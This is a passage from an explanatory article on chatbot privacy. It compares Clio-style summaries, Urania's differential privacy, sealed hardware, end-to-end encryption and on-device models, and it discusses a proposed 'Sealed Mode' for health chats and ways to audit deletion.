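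Anthropic accepted that such attacks pose a risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it opened Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to outside researchers in a pilot. It also commissioned an outside privacy audit, whose testers could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider an outsider who plants chats, and that such a person could read the summaries once they are published. Few people would go to this trouble over a stranger's letter, but someone targeting a politician or a former partner might.

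Clio doesn't by itself reduce how long chats are stored, because Anthropic keeps the originals under its usual rules. Its summaries are also a poor replacement for training data. A developer could learn from them that people find the chatbot's letters too harsh, but would then need to pay writers for better examples or ask users to donate some.

### Adding a mathematical guarantee

Clio depends on models to notice what is private. Urania, a system from Google Research (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, *Urania*, 2025), instead uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the published result. A model turns each chat into keywords, and an algorithm groups similar chats in a way that hides each one's influence. The system then counts the keywords in each group, adds random noise to the counts and drops rare words. A model writes the summary from the remaining keywords.

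If one chat can add at most k keywords to the counts, a standard form of noise has an average size of

k / ε

where a smaller ε means stronger privacy. With five keywords and ε at 1, a count would typically be off by about 5. That hardly matters when 10,000 chats mention Parkinson's disease, but it hides whether one particular chat did.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues compared Urania with a pipeline modelled on Clio and found that Urania's output revealed less to a simple attack. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?*, a Google paper from November 2026, reports that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to those made without a privacy guarantee. It also applies the method to prompts from real users, so Urania has moved beyond laboratory tests. Google researchers did both studies, and one of them, Peter Kairouz, also co-wrote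 the attack on Clio, so independent tests would be useful.

The noise also hides rare problems, which are often what a safety team most wants to find. Repeated reports weaken the privacy guarantee for anyone whose chats appear in many of them. According to *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method, most earlier methods report each attribute separately, so a developer might learn how many people complained and how many wrote in Portuguese, but not how many complained in Portuguese.

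Urania's guarantee covers what Google publishes, but Google still holds the chats. In 2025 the company described another system, called provably private insights, which it first used for the Recorder app on its phones. The phone encrypts a transcript, a model sorts it by topic inside protected hardware, and only totals with random noise added leave that hardware. Google's staff never need to see the text, but developers learn even less from totals than from summaries.

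### Chats the provider cannot read

A service can use end-to-end encryption, which locks the chat history with keys that only the user's devices hold, so that its staff, a thief or the police can't read the text on its servers. Apple's new Siri app, which Apple (2026) announced in June, syncs conversations between devices through iCloud. Tinycore Studios (2026), a small software company, reports that the iCloud copy is end-to-end encrypted. Apple's privacy page, *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, confirms this protection for Siri settings and a small sample of requests.

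The Siri app keeps conversations forever by default, according to Tom's Guide's *The new Siri app in iOS 27 is keeping receipts on everything*. MacRumors (2026) reported before the launch that users would also be able to choose 30 days or a year. End-to-end encryption makes a long history much less dangerous on Apple's servers than the same history would be on OpenAI's, but a user who loses every key also loses the history. Encryption also doesn't protect the history from someone who borrows the user's unlocked laptop.

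Encrypting the history doesn't protect a message while the chatbot is answering it, because the model needs the unencrypted text. Sealed hardware, also called confidential computing, is meant to protect the message during this step. A chip in the server calculates and signs a fingerprint of the software running there. The user's phone checks the fingerprint against a list of approved software. If it matches, the phone encrypts the message so that only that machine can decrypt it. The software answers and then discards the message.

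Apple has processed some requests this way since 2024 through Private Cloud Compute. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the system's extension to Google's data centres in June 2026. Apple still controls the software there, and its devices accept only versions it has approved. The largest model behind the new Siri has 1.2 trillion parameters, according to The Next Web (2026), so sealed processing can handle very large models. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief, as saying that requests were "never stored". Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, for some features on its own phones.

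Meta brought the idea to chatbots on May 13, 2026, when it announced Incognito Chat for Meta AI on WhatsApp. Meta processes the messages in an environment it cannot access, according to PPC Land (2026). According to Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations*, Meta stores no conversations on its servers, and messages disappear by default. Users therefore give up their chat history. Christakis calls Incognito Chat the first mass-market case of confidentiality enforced by design instead of by promise.

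Users of sealed hardware have to trust the chip makers. Because attackers may find ways around the chips' protections, Apple's engineers also require that outsiders be able to inspect every layer of software on the machine.

A provider that can't read a chat also can't step in to prevent harm. Christakis discusses three cases from 2025 and 2026, including mass shootings at Tumbler Ridge in Canada and Florida State University, that raised the question of when a provider should alert the police. Nobody outside the companies knows how often such alerts are right, so it is hard to judge how much safety would be lost without them. Automated checks inside the sealed machine could still refuse a request or show a crisis line without reporting the user.

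Sealed processing doesn't help models improve unless the provider adds something else, such as asking users to donate particular chats or releasing totals with noise added as Google does for Recorder.

A model that runs on the user's own device can answer without sending the chat to a server. The main limit is memory. Developers often compress models to about half a byte per parameter, so a model with 1.2 trillion parameters would take up 600 gigabytes. A device with 12 gigabytes could hold at most 24 billion parameters, even with nothing else running. Apple therefore handles simple requests on the device and sends harder ones to its servers. Its most capable on-device model needs recent hardware, such as an iPad or Mac with at least 12 gigabytes of memory, so this kind of privacy costs money. A local model may also send queries to other companies when it searches the web.

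### Sealed Mode for sensitive topics

Christakis proposes combining several of these protections in a "Sealed Mode" for the most sensitive conversations, starting with health. The provider would delete these chats quickly and would not train on them, use them to choose ads or pick them at random for human review. Because temporary chats don't retain medical details, which can make medical answers less safe, users could keep a separate profile of their illnesses, medicines and allergies. They could read or delete it at any time, and the ordinary chatbot couldn't use it. Encryption and, where possible, sealed hardware would help enforce these rules.

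Cao and colleagues offer some support for changing the product as well as warning people about it. Most of their interviewees confided in a chatbot even though they didn't believe it could care about them, so a reminder that it was a machine would probably have changed little.

One likely objection is that people would use Sealed Mode to hide abuse. Christakis would limit the mode to health and wellbeing, keep narrow automated checks for dangers such as imminent self-harm, and allow human review only under strict, recorded criteria. The topic limit is the weakest of these safeguards. The letter to Tom is about illness, money and a family quarrel, so a strict filter might block it, while a loose one would let almost anything through. Preventing abuse would therefore depend mostly on the automated checks.

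Cost is another objection. Christakis accepts that such designs may be slower or more expensive, or offer fewer features. He also cites estimates that OpenAI lost close to $8 billion in 2025 and that only about 5% of its roughly 800 million weekly users paid. A free mode without ads or training would bring in no direct revenue. Meta and Apple already pay for sealed processing, but they have large incomes from ads and devices. A company that depends on subscriptions might have to limit free use.

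The provider would also lose health data for training, which clinicians and volunteers could only partly replace. A harder problem is that people often don't notice they are about to share something sensitive. The service could suggest Sealed Mode when a chat turns to illness, but the first messages would already be in ordinary storage, so it would need to move the whole chat into Sealed Mode and erase the original.

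### How could anyone verify deletion?

Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so nobody can prove that every copy of a chat has been deleted. But outsiders can check that the copies in known places are gone, or that a system could not have made any.

An auditor could open test accounts, write chats that each contain a unique phrase, delete them and search the provider's databases for the phrases after 30 days. If 1% of deleted chats survive, 300 test chats give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one in 1,000 survives, the auditor would need about 3,000 test chats for the same chance. The provider's staff must not be able to recognise the test accounts, and the auditor must search logs, backups and training datasets as well as the main database. European data protection authorities can demand this access, but none seems to have published such a test of a chatbot.

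A deletion log is easier to provide. The provider would record a fingerprint of each deleted chat, with the time, in a public list that it could add to but not alter. The woman could check that her letter was on it. This would make it harder for the provider to backdate a deletion, but it could still log a deletion and keep the text. OpenAI already keeps a record of each erasure request, though users can't use it to check anything.

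Encryption can strengthen a provider's promise to delete chats. If the provider encrypts each chat with a separate key and destroys that key, every encrypted copy becomes unreadable, including those in backups that would otherwise last for months. This doesn't affect copies made from the readable text, such as those in training datasets. Users would also need evidence that the key is gone, which sealed hardware running published software could provide.

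The strongest checks in use today apply to systems designed not to store chats. Apple publishes the software for its sealed servers for outsiders to inspect, and says it will do the same for the version on Google's machines. It also promises security researchers access to working machines that run this version, and keeps a tamper-evident list of the Google hardware involved. For saved histories in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, users still have to rely mostly on the provider's assurances.

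Christakis sets out three ways to oversee Sealed Mode that would also suit ordinary deletion. Companies could make their own declarations, which is quick but hard to verify. An industry standard would allow outside audits but take time to write. Certification by a regulator would be the most credible, though it might not keep up with changes to the product. A standard or a regulator's inspection could include a test with planted chats, which wouldn't require providers to redesign their services.
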